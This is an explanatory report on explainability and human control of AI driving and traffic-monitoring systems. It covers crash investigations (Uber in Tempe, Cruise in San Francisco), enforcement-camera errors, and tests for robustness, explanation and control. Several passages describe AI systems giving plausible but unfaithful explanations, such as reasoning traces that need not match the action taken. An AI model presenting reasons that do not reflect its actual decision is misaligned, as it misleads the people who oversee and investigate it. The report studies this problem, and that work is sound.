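# Explainable and human-controllable AI for driving and traffic monitoring: what is required and what exists

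## What do driving and traffic-monitoring systems do, and who relies on them?

Artificial intelligence is used on public roads mainly to drive vehicles and to monitor traffic. Driving systems use camera images and other sensor readings from a vehicle to work out where it should go over the next few seconds. Traffic-monitoring systems use images from fixed cameras, or readings from roadside sensors, to count vehicles, detect crashes, forecast congestion, set traffic lights or identify violations. Both kinds now rely heavily on neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This makes it hard to find out why a system produced a particular output. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to find out.

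*A Study of Situational Reasoning for Traffic Understanding* (Zhang, Kollaa and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what software needs to know to explain a traffic scene. In its example, a fixed camera overlooks an intersection where a car is waiting at a green light because a pedestrian is still on the crossing in front of it. To explain the wait, the software needs some common sense (intersections have crosswalks, and cars drive over them) and some traffic law (cars yield to people on a crosswalk). With both, a language model can conclude that "the car is waiting for pedestrians", though the example is an illustration and not a measured result.

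A car may also be stopped for reasons other than pedestrians. A queue ahead can hold it back after the light changes, as in one of the simulated scenarios of *A Traffic Prediction-Based Individualized Driver Warning System to Reduce Red Light Violations* (2024). A driver turning left may be yielding to an oncoming car. Another vehicle may be stuck in the intersection after entering from a road with a red light. Under the formal safety model in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the car with the green light should then brake, because having priority does not entitle it to ignore a vehicle already there. The car may also have broken down. To catch faulty vehicles in simulation, *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) flags any vehicle that stays at 8 km/h or less for at least two seconds in the middle of the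 intersection. This works there because the simulated traffic included nobody to yield to, but on a real street the same threshold would also flag drivers who are correctly yielding.

### The view from the car and the view from the roadside

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, by Gilpin and Ilievski, calls a vehicle's view first-person and a stationary camera's view third-person. The systems' tasks depend on which view they have.

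Inside the car, perception first turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where pedestrians are, whether the light is green and which lane the car is in. Prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. Planning then decides what the car should do. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides planning into three layers: the route to the destination, the behaviour at this moment (such as yielding to a pedestrian), and the exact path and speed that carry out that behaviour. The result is a trajectory, the sequence of positions the car should occupy. Finally, control issues the steering, throttle and brake commands that make the car follow the trajectory.

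The most basic task of roadside monitoring is counting the vehicles in each lane. Event detection means identifying unusual scenes, such as a crash or a stranded vehicle, and forecasting means estimating how traffic will develop. Signal control uses measurements to change the lights. In the simple controller that *Specification and Verification of Distributed Embedded Systems* (2010) describes, a light turns green only if a car or a pedestrian is waiting in that direction. Otherwise it stays red, and the opposing light receives a message that it can stay green for another round. Enforcement means identifying violations, which takes more than perception. Gilpin and Ilievski give the example of software that detects an overlap between a vehicle and a bike lane but cannot deduce that the overlap is an offence. They observe that most monitoring research has concentrated on perceptual tasks, such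 as counting lanes, and that questions about causes have received more attention only recently.

A driving system's own detections and plan exist somewhere in its memory, so in principle somebody can look up why the car waited. A roadside system must infer the reason from the car's motion and whatever else is in the picture, though it may have a better view. A parked van, for example, can hide a pedestrian from the car while leaving her visible to a camera on a pole. Driving systems must also infer why other vehicles behave as they do. Before a car overtakes a stationary vehicle, its software needs some estimate of why that vehicle is stationary.

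### Three ways to build a driving system

How much people can inspect depends on how engineers built the system. In a modular design, they develop perception, prediction, planning and control as separate parts, and they can inspect the result that each part passes to the next. For the car at the green light, an engineer can check whether the list of detected objects contained a pedestrian, whether her predicted path crossed the car's, and whether this was why the planner made the car yield. If the car stopped for a shadow, the error appears in the object list. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider easier error tracing an advantage of modular systems. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), however, hand-made interfaces and rules adapt badly to rare and complex situations, and a mistake in perception spreads through every later stage.

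An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor input into a driving plan, although engineers often keep control separate. The network learns by imitating recorded human driving or by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a score. Its output is usually a trajectory. Hu and colleagues write one common form as

$$a_t = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{\Phi},$$

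where $a_t$ is the action chosen at time $t$, each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is a point that the car should reach at a given future moment, and $\Phi$ is the number of points. A plan to stand still is a run of nearly identical points. The list looks the same whether the car is yielding to a pedestrian, standing behind a queue or reacting to a shadow, so the output by itself contains no reason at all. Between input and output lie millions of numbers, none of which needs to correspond to anything a person would call "pedestrian". *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) contains the stronger claim that, without language, such models offer no principled way to inspect their reasoning or to steer them with explicit commands. That seems a little too strong on the first count. One can still alter the input, for example by erasing the pedestrian from the image, and watch whether the plan changes.

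The newest of the three designs adds language. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in images and text and produces text as well as actions. Hu and colleagues reduce it to

$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, which consists of camera images, perhaps laser distance measurements, the car's speed, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". $F$ is a large model trained on pictures and text, with learned parameters $\theta$, and $H$ is the "head" that converts the model's internal result into an action. Some heads output the action as words or symbols, some calculate its numerical values directly, some score a set of candidate paths and pick one, and some start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path.

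*ExploreVLA* (2026) traces a shift from systems that described the driving scene but did not control the car to systems that combine language and planning in one network. EMMA detects objects and plans within a single model, and AutoVLA produces a trajectory and written reasoning steps, called a reasoning trace, in the same pass. For the car at the green light, the trace might be "a pedestrian is on the crossing, so wait". An inspector can read this trace, which an ordinary end-to-end model does not provide.

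A model's correct driving action is poor evidence that the reasons it gives are correct. In an example from *Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025), two model variants gave the same correct answer to a question about yielding, but one gave wrong reasoning that missed a key object in the scene. Hu and colleagues present vision-language-action models (VLAs) as more interpretable than their predecessors, but still list interpretability among the open problems.

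In a dual-system VLA, a large model reasons slowly and passes guidance to a faster planner, which computes the path and can enforce physical and safety limits. The guidance is another point that people can inspect. If it is text, a person can read exactly what the planner received, but if it consists of internal numbers, the person has the same difficulty as with an end-to-end model.

### Who is driving

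The industry uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, to determine who is responsible for driving a car, because the car's design does not settle this. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) distinguishes six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | Example | Who drives while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Blind-spot warning, automatic emergency braking | The person |
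| 1 | Driver assistance | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together | The person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Traffic-jam chauffeur | The system, but the person must take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Local driverless taxi | The system, within set conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | A driverless car for all roads and conditions | The system |

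The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems at Level 2 and below are what this report calls driver assistance, and a human must supervise them and remains responsible. According to a summary chart from SAE (2022), users of these systems are driving even when their feet are off the pedals. From Level 3 up, SAE uses the term "automated driving system" for a system that performs the whole driving task.

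A level applies to the feature that is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 0 on the next. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the person, even if the person doesn't perform it. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. Product names are a poor guide to the level. Tesla sells "Full Self-Driving" as a Level 2 feature, whereas Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4 in selected cities.

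Every feature below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as when and where the feature is meant to function. For a robotaxi, the domain may be the streets of one city. For the Level 3 feature that Mercedes-Benz offered until January 2026, it was motorway traffic jams at up to 64 km/h. When conditions fall outside the domain, a Level 3 system asks the person to take over, and a Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop on its own if nobody responds.

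### Who asks, and what they want to know

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people who need explanations into road users, developers, regulators and insurers, and car company executives. It adds that a layperson may be satisfied with a simple explanation, while an engineer needs enough detail to debug the system. This grouping suits driving systems better than traffic monitoring, because it has no obvious place for traffic-centre staff. The "road users" group also covers people in very different positions.

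A passenger whose driverless taxi does not move at a green light wants to know why and whether something is wrong. A short answer is enough because she cannot drive the taxi. A driver supervising a Level 2 feature more urgently needs to know whether the system has detected a pedestrian or he must brake himself. He needs the answer before the car moves, and he has perhaps a second to take it in.

A remote assistant helps from another location, answering the vehicle's queries or suggesting a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Remote driving, in which the distant person takes over the driving, is a separate function. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reported that the 2021 revision of SAE's scale added a term for each. A remote assistant needs to know how the vehicle has classified the obstacle, because the vehicle should wait for a pedestrian but continue if the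 obstacle is a mislabelled plastic bag.

The operator in a traffic centre watches dozens of intersections. She wants to know whether this car has broken down, is in a queue or is just yielding, not how it works internally. A breakdown calls for a tow truck and a queue might call for a longer green light, but ordinary yielding calls for neither.

After an accident, insurers and police officers want to know what happened, who is responsible and why, Gilpin and Ilievski note. An investigator will want the sequence of detections and plans with their times, and will also ask whether the car would have moved if the pedestrian had not been there. Some of the data needed to answer these questions should exist, because the first global rules for automated driving systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require vehicles to store safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules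 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The people with the most at stake may never have chosen to use the system. If an enforcement camera reports the waiting driver for blocking the intersection, he needs to know what the software counted as the offence and what evidence would overturn the report. If the car had instead moved off and hit the pedestrian, she or her family would ask whether the system had detected her and, if it had, why the car moved.

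### What counts as an explanation

In this report, an explanation is any statement, picture or set of scores meant to tell a person why a system produced a particular output. Atakishiyev and colleagues list the usual questions that call for one: why, why not, what if, and how to. The passenger is asking a "why not" question (why are we not moving?), and the investigator's question is partly a "what if".

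An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision and plausible if people find it convincing, and it can be either one without the other. Suppose the car at the green light stopped because its network detected the brake lights of a van ahead, but the screen shows "waiting for pedestrian". A passenger who looks up and sees a pedestrian will find this plausible, but the message is unfaithful and will mislead her about what the car does when there is a pedestrian and no van. A faithful explanation, meanwhile, might consist of a thousand weighted numbers that convince nobody. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system *explainable* if it outputs an explanation along with its decision, and they warn that this explanation may not reflect the causal chain. They reserve *interpretable* for systems simple enough that an experienced user can follow the path from input to output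 directly.

They also distinguish justification, an account of why a decision was good regardless of how the system computed it. "Cars must yield to people on a crosswalk" justifies the wait even if the software stopped for the van. A justification may be enough for a court deciding whether the car behaved lawfully, but an engineer who has to predict the next stop needs to know what caused this one.

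A second distinction is where the explanation comes from. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that was not built to be explainable, often using only the model's inputs and outputs. A built-in (or *ante-hoc*) explanation comes directly from the information the system used to decide, as when a rule-based planner reports the rule it applied. Built-in explanations are more likely to be faithful, but they are available only for systems whose working parts a person can read. A VLA's reasoning trace is hard to classify. It looks built-in because the same network produces both the trace and the trajectory, but this does not guarantee that the trajectory depended on the trace.

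When someone asks a roadside camera system "why", the question can be about the street or about the software. A witness at the corner could explain why a car is waiting, but not why the software produced the sentence "the car is waiting for pedestrians". The general knowledge that Zhang and colleagues describe suggests this sentence for almost any car stopped at a green light, whether or not anyone is on the crossing. The system's answer can therefore be true without being based on the image.

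## Why do the stakes make explanation and control urgent?

Two crashes that US authorities investigated in detail show how important it can be to know why an automated driving system acted as it did. In the first, the system misjudged a pedestrian until it was too late to stop. In the second, the car hit a pedestrian it probably could not have avoided, then made her injuries worse.

### The death in Tempe

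On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) for most of that time. The sequence below comes from the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

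| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
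| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its previous positions. As a result, it several times treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no record of movement. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

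At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her, and at 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s². At 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s, the stopping distance at that rate is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres},$$

and only about 22 metres were left. Uber had programmed the system to hold back braking for one second in such an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the supervising driver was supposed to take over, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. When the second ended, the software still could not prevent the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

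The car gave the driver very little information. Its tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, and for the last 19 minutes it showed nothing that required a response. But she had a clear view of the road and was not looking at it. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time, and it named her inattention as the probable cause.

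It also criticised Uber for relying on her, since people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as the system improves. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. A more informative screen would probably not have helped, because the driver wasn't looking at it. An audible warning might have helped, and the repeated changes of class could have triggered one, although drivers soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounds for every uncertain object.

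The explanation was more useful after the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of the software and reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and it does not show which change mattered most because the later version also contained other improvements.

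A wrong explanation of the crash would have suggested the wrong repair. The NTSB's data show that the software tracked the woman until the crash and kept mispredicting her path. Gilpin and Ilievski write instead that it dismissed her as a false detection. Their explanation implies that engineers should have made the software dismiss fewer objects, which would not have corrected its predictions.

### The Cruise crash and what the company reported

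On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise staff told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate what the car did. It filed both reports with California's utilities commission, with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

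The car had detected and tracked the pedestrian before the Nissan hit her, but it had not accounted for a possible collision between the two. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that an ordinary human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car stopped within two seconds, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. The software had lost track of her position and misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. It was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different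 speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging. Some of them met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that day and planned to show a 45-second video of the whole crash. The connection failed during the showing, and nobody described the dragging aloud because staff had decided to rely on the video. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., but left the dragging out of its written report an hour later. NHTSA's consent order, a settlement with binding conditions, confirms that Cruise omitted the dragging from the report and had already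 sent the video. In a follow-up report about a week later, Cruise said that there was nothing to update. Only the 30-day report included the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and the company's misunderstanding of its obligations to them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those inside General Motors.

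California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped its driverless operations nationwide, recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software and later paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise acknowledged that its chief executive and other senior staff had left. Even if the video had played perfectly, it would not have shown the regulator why the car moved a second time, because no camera recorded that the software had classified the collision as a side impact.

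### Wrongful stops and wrongful fines

Traffic-monitoring errors usually do less physical damage, but they can lead armed police to stop an innocent driver. In 2009, a plate reader in San Francisco misread a 3 on Denise Green's license plate as a 7, producing the number of a stolen truck. Officers stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her without checking the plate by eye. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find the stop unlawful, because an unconfirmed match from the reader did not necessarily justify it.

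In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police forced a woman and four girls out of their car and onto the ground, and handcuffed some of them. The car's plate had been read correctly, but the stolen vehicle with that number was a motorcycle from another state. In both cases the alert concerned a different kind of vehicle from the one in front of the officers. An alert that explained the match, including the vehicle type and state, could have exposed the mistake if anyone had read it. These cases can't be used to estimate how often plate readers err.

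Some figures exist on mistaken tickets from enforcement cameras. In 2012 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that a car stopped at a red light had received a speed-camera ticket for going 38 mph in a 25 mph zone. A reviewer had approved the ticket even though the camera's video showed the car standing still. City officials had put the system's error rate below 1%, but an audit the newspaper obtained in 2014 put it above 10%. New York's transit authority acknowledged in 2024 that bus-mounted cameras had led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets, including several hundred for legally parked cars. An error rate can't be calculated from that count without the number of correct tickets.

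### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

These harms have to be weighed against the crashes that automated driving prevents. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared human drivers with the company's robotaxis, which had driven 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025. They took the human crash rates from police records in the areas where Waymo operates and adjusted them for the streets that its cars use most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

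Differences that large are hard to dismiss, even from a company measuring its own product. But the human crash rate is partly an estimate, because people do not report every crash to the police, and serious crashes are rare enough to leave a wide margin of error around the 85%. The results also apply only to Waymo's cars in the cities where they operate. They do not show how another company's system, or driver assistance in a privately owned car, would perform.

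### Is measured safety enough?

If a robotaxi fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would, one could reasonably argue that its inner workings don't matter. Doctors prescribe some drugs that trials have shown to be effective without fully understanding how they work. On this view, holding back a safer fleet until engineers can explain its decisions would lead to avoidable deaths. We also don't demand much explanation from human drivers, whose accounts can be wrong. The supervising driver in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not.

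I find this persuasive on one question, whether a fleet should be on the road at all. No explanation, however clear, can establish that a fleet crashes less often than human drivers do. Establishing that requires crash data from many miles of driving and a fair comparison with human drivers.

It also takes a great many miles when the harm is rare. Human drivers in the United States are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. For a fleet with a rate of exactly one, the chance of driving $n$ million miles without a death is

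$$P = e^{-n/100}.$$

A fleet only as safe as human drivers in this respect would have a 57% chance of a spotless record over 56.7 million miles, so such a record would be weak evidence that the fleet was any safer. The chance falls below 5% only after about 300 million miles, and by then the company will have replaced the software several times.

Averages can also hide an existing fault. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had struck Uber's. This record did not show that the software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's drivers occasionally met such people, and their training covered such encounters, so an engineer could have found the gap before a crash by asking what path the software would predict for someone crossing there.

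The Cruise crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. In a table of crash rates, it counts as one injury crash, which a human driver would probably have had too. The table does not show the dragging, the part Cruise could have prevented. Crash rates also miss dangerous conduct that happens to hurt nobody, such as Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

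Explanation matters less for deciding who should pay after a crash. A law can make the operator liable for whatever its cars do, and an injured pedestrian could then receive compensation without anyone finding out what the software had classified her as. But a regulator deciding whether the other 949 cars may keep driving needs to know the cause, and so does a driver contesting a fine. A camera system that is right 99% of the time still wrongly accuses some drivers, who can't prove the error with the overall accuracy figure but can with video of their car standing at the red light.

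These cases called mostly for fairly modest measures: a record of what the system detected and planned, an honest account of it to the authorities, and a warning early enough for a person to act on. None of them required a car that talks to its passengers. The Tempe records were readable because Uber's system was modular and labelled each object it tracked. In an end-to-end model, the discarding of tracking history, or an equivalent fault, would have been much harder to find.

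## What does it take to be robust, explainable and controllable over time?

A data record and a timely warning would have helped in Tempe and San Francisco, but buyers and regulators also need to know what to require of a system before it causes harm. Gilpin and Ilievski propose four principles for AI in traffic, that it should be controllable, adaptive, responsible and explainable (CARE). They credit these to a 2020 research agenda by Akata and colleagues on combining human and artificial intelligence. In that agenda, the C stands for "collaborative", as it does in Gilpin and Ilievski's own introduction. The difference matters because software can collaborate with a traffic operator by giving her useful information and still leave her unable to overrule it.

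In their short descriptions of the principles, an adaptive system copes with new situations, an explainable one puts its knowledge into a form people can read, and a responsible one lets people communicate with it meaningfully. The last description leaves out most of what responsibility usually means. Even if Cruise's car had communicated perfectly with the company's staff, they could still have left the dragging out of their report. Responsibility lies with people and companies. An assessment should therefore check who has to answer for a system's decisions and whether they keep the records to do so.

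For software that people use directly, Gilpin and Ilievski also ask for robustness, quick reactions and high availability. They do not specify how quick or how available the software must be, so almost any product could claim to meet these requirements. Each property therefore needs a test that a system can fail.

### Robustness: a limit for every condition

A system is robust if it keeps working under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in its training data. Gilpin and Ilievski give two examples of failures, a monitoring system that becomes unreliable in rain, sleet and snow, and a car that runs over a fallen branch because it has never encountered one. They also cite an experiment in which a few pieces of tape made a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph sign.

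Like a fleet's crash rate, an average error rate can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose a camera miscounts 2% of vehicles in clear weather and 15% in snow, and 5% of the traffic passes in snow. Its overall error is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 15\% = 2.65\%,$$

which looks acceptable, although the camera is more than seven times worse in snow. A buyer can avoid this by setting a maximum error $e_{\max}$ for every condition $k$ that the system is likely to meet:

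$$e_k \le e_{\max} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Gilpin and Ilievski observe that nobody can list all the ways an automated car can fail, so the system also needs to detect when it is in a situation it can't handle. Testers can present it with conditions that were left out of its training and count how often it alerts someone or falls back on a safe action. They also have to count how often it does this needlessly, because a car that stops for every unfamiliar object would do well on the first count but block the road. They have to repeat the tests from time to time, because a new lane layout or a new kind of scooter can make a familiar intersection unfamiliar even if the software hasn't changed.

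### Explanation: a named user and a task

An explanation has to pass two separate tests, one for faithfulness and one for usefulness. To check faithfulness, a tester can remove the stated cause and see whether the decision changes. If the screen shows "waiting for pedestrian", the car should plan to move when the tester erases the pedestrian from its input and changes nothing else. The measure of faithfulness is the share of explanations that pass. Failures need further checking, though, because if a van is also blocking the road, the car will stay put without the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian alone would have made it wait.

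Usefulness depends on who receives the explanation. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. On this definition, a manufacturer that calls its car "explainable" without naming the group and the goal has left the claim unfinished. Once both are known, a simple measure is

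$$U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}},$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks that the user gets right with or without the explanation. The user might be the traffic-centre operator, and the task might be choosing between a tow truck, a longer green light and no action. If she chooses correctly in 80 of 100 cases without explanations and in 90 with them, $U$ is 0.10.

Testers should calculate $U$ separately for cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong. An explanation that merely makes the operator agree with the system more often will improve her results in the first group and worsen them in the second. If the system is usually right, the overall figure will still look good.

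Leue and colleagues also include correctness in the definition, so that only "provably correct" information counts as an explanation. This is a sensible goal for a standard, but it requires provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. They concede that a completely correct model of the surroundings is a problem, and nobody has a provably correct account of how a large trained driving network reaches a decision. It is a weaker requirement that a measured share of explanations be faithful, but testers can check it now.

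### Control: delay, success and persistence

A system is controllable if an authorised person's instruction takes effect in time. Testers can measure the delay and the share of instructions that the system carries out. Suppose a city wants a signal controller to obey an operator's emergency instructions more than 99% of the time. Twelve successes in twelve trials would be poor evidence of this, because a controller that obeys only 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all twelve. To reach the same level of confidence about 99%, the city needs $n$ trials without a single failure, where

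$$0.99^n < 0.05, \quad \text{so } n \ge 299.$$

This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real emergencies. Simulation makes it practical to run 299 trials, but a simulator may leave out problems, such as a faulty radio link, that would cause a failure in a real emergency.

A correction also has to keep working after software updates. Engineers can turn each correction into a test case, run it on every new version, and measure persistence as the share of past corrections that still work. Uber's replay of the Tempe recording on later software was a test of this kind. A single recording is not enough, because the new version might handle that woman on that road but fail with someone who walks more slowly. Other instructions should be temporary. An operator who closes a lane for roadworks wants the closure to end when the works do, so the system needs to store how long each instruction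 should last.

### Who needs which explanation

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, divides the people who need explanations into end users, technical staff, and a third group of regulators, investigators and insurers, much as Atakishiyev and colleagues do. Omeiza lists pedestrians with reduced mobility separately, and cites a design study suggesting that wheelchair users may need signals built into the street or the wheelchair.

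This grouping is also too broad to design for, so the table below gives a plausible need for each main user. These needs are judgements that a developer would have to test.

| User | Time available | Suitable explanation | Test of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | A minute or more | One sentence on why the car is not doing what she expected | Can she predict when it will move? |
| Supervising driver | About a second | A signal that directs his attention to the hazard | Does he brake sooner? |
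| Pedestrian | A second or two | An outward signal that the car is yielding | Does she cross only when it is? |
| Remote assistant | Seconds | A picture, with the car's classification of the obstacle | Does the assistant correct wrong classifications? |
| Traffic-centre operator | Under a minute | The type of event, its location and a picture | Does she send the right help? |
| Engineer or investigator | Days or weeks | Timed detections and plans, and software that can replay them | Can a second investigator confirm the cause? |
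| Accused driver | Until the deadline for an appeal | The rule, the evidence and the way to contest it | Can he identify a wrong accusation? |

Leue and colleagues describe two cases in which a traffic-management system at an intersection explains its decisions. Alice is a passenger in an automated car. Before she notices any problem, the system tells her that roadworks have slowed her usual route and that the car will take another. Bob is driving an emergency vehicle towards an intersection that he can't see clearly. He asks the system how to get through quickly and safely, and it shows a route on his navigation display, with live images of the intersection so that he can check the route himself.

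They conclude from these cases that a system needs to adapt an explanation's form, content, timing and scope to the person. Correctness also matters more for Bob, because he might drive into crossing traffic if the system is wrong, whereas Alice would probably just arrive late. But they invented both people and did not test the system with anyone. A real ambulance driver at high speed might find live video more distracting than helpful.

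Omeiza did test people, but all of them played the same role. In an online study, 101 participants viewed picture sequences of an automated car in traffic and then took a quiz about its behaviour. Each group received one type of explanation. The group told why the car had *not* done something else averaged 20.2, compared with 17.8 for the group told why it had acted as it did and 16.1 for the group told only what it was doing. The type of explanation mattered most in emergencies and collisions. Trust did not rise in any group.

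Even one kind of user can need different explanations for different tasks. The "why not" group was best at predicting the car's actions and identifying who had broken a traffic rule, while the "why" group was best at judging the current situation. Participants rated the "why" explanations higher than the "why not" ones, so a developer who only asks people which explanation they like may choose the less useful one. Every participant was in the passenger's position, so the study can't show that investigators need different explanations from passengers, but the differences between their jobs seem reason enough to think they do.

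### Where the requirements conflict

One of Omeiza's "why not" explanations takes 34 words to describe a car emerging from a side road and the rule that it should have yielded. At four words a second, an adult needs 8.5 seconds to read it, and in that time a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 120 metres. This is fine for a passenger who wants to know afterwards why their vehicle stopped, but a supervising driver would get the reason long after they needed to act. The driver needs a sound or a light first and the sentence later, if at all. Leue and colleagues allow for this by making timing a separate requirement, since a system can explain before, during or after an event.

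A system that obeys every instruction can be dangerous. A car should refuse a passenger's order to go at a green light while someone is on the crossing, but it should usually obey a firefighter who tells it to drive over a solid line. Gilpin and Ilievski want users of automated driving to be able to customise and control the software's behaviour. That is reasonable for choosing a route or a longer following distance, but less so for a following distance that leaves no room to brake. The control test therefore needs a list of who may order what, and testers should count both the unsafe orders that the system obeys and the legitimate ones that it ignores. They should also include forged orders, because an attacker can try to use any channel through which officials can direct a car.

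Precise rules are easy to explain but can work badly in new situations. Gilpin and Ilievski imagine a car that meets a family of geese. Its engineers could add a rule about geese, or rely on an existing rule about animals crossing the road. A rule about geese would give a more exact explanation but would not help with ducks. The broader rule covers both, though it may not account for the goslings that are probably following the first few.

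Keeping records reduces privacy. Omeiza points out that someone who tracks an automated car can learn where its passenger is, which routes she uses and when she usually travels. A longer record gives an investigator more evidence, but it also exposes more about the passenger and everyone the cameras film. A company can reduce the exposure by keeping detailed data only from around the time of a crash, but it then loses the records of near misses that might have revealed a fault earlier.

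### What laws and standards demand

Most of the rules below require safety and some form of record. The clearest requirements for explanation are in a law whose duties do not apply yet and in a voluntary standard.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Explanation | Data record | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, traffic management | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | For the operator | Yes | Yes |
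| EU AI Act, vehicles | Leaves the details to vehicle law | No | No | No |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | A safety case for the whole system | Yes | Where a person may have to take over |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Partly in force | Information for regulators and inspectors | Authorisation can require it | Where a person may have to take over |
| US federal crash-reporting order | Last amended in 2025 | No | A crash report | No |
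| California's rules | In force | No | Sensor data before a collision | Yes |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats traffic infrastructure and cars very differently. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A signal controller that could give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at once would plausibly qualify, while a camera that only counts cars for city planners probably would not.

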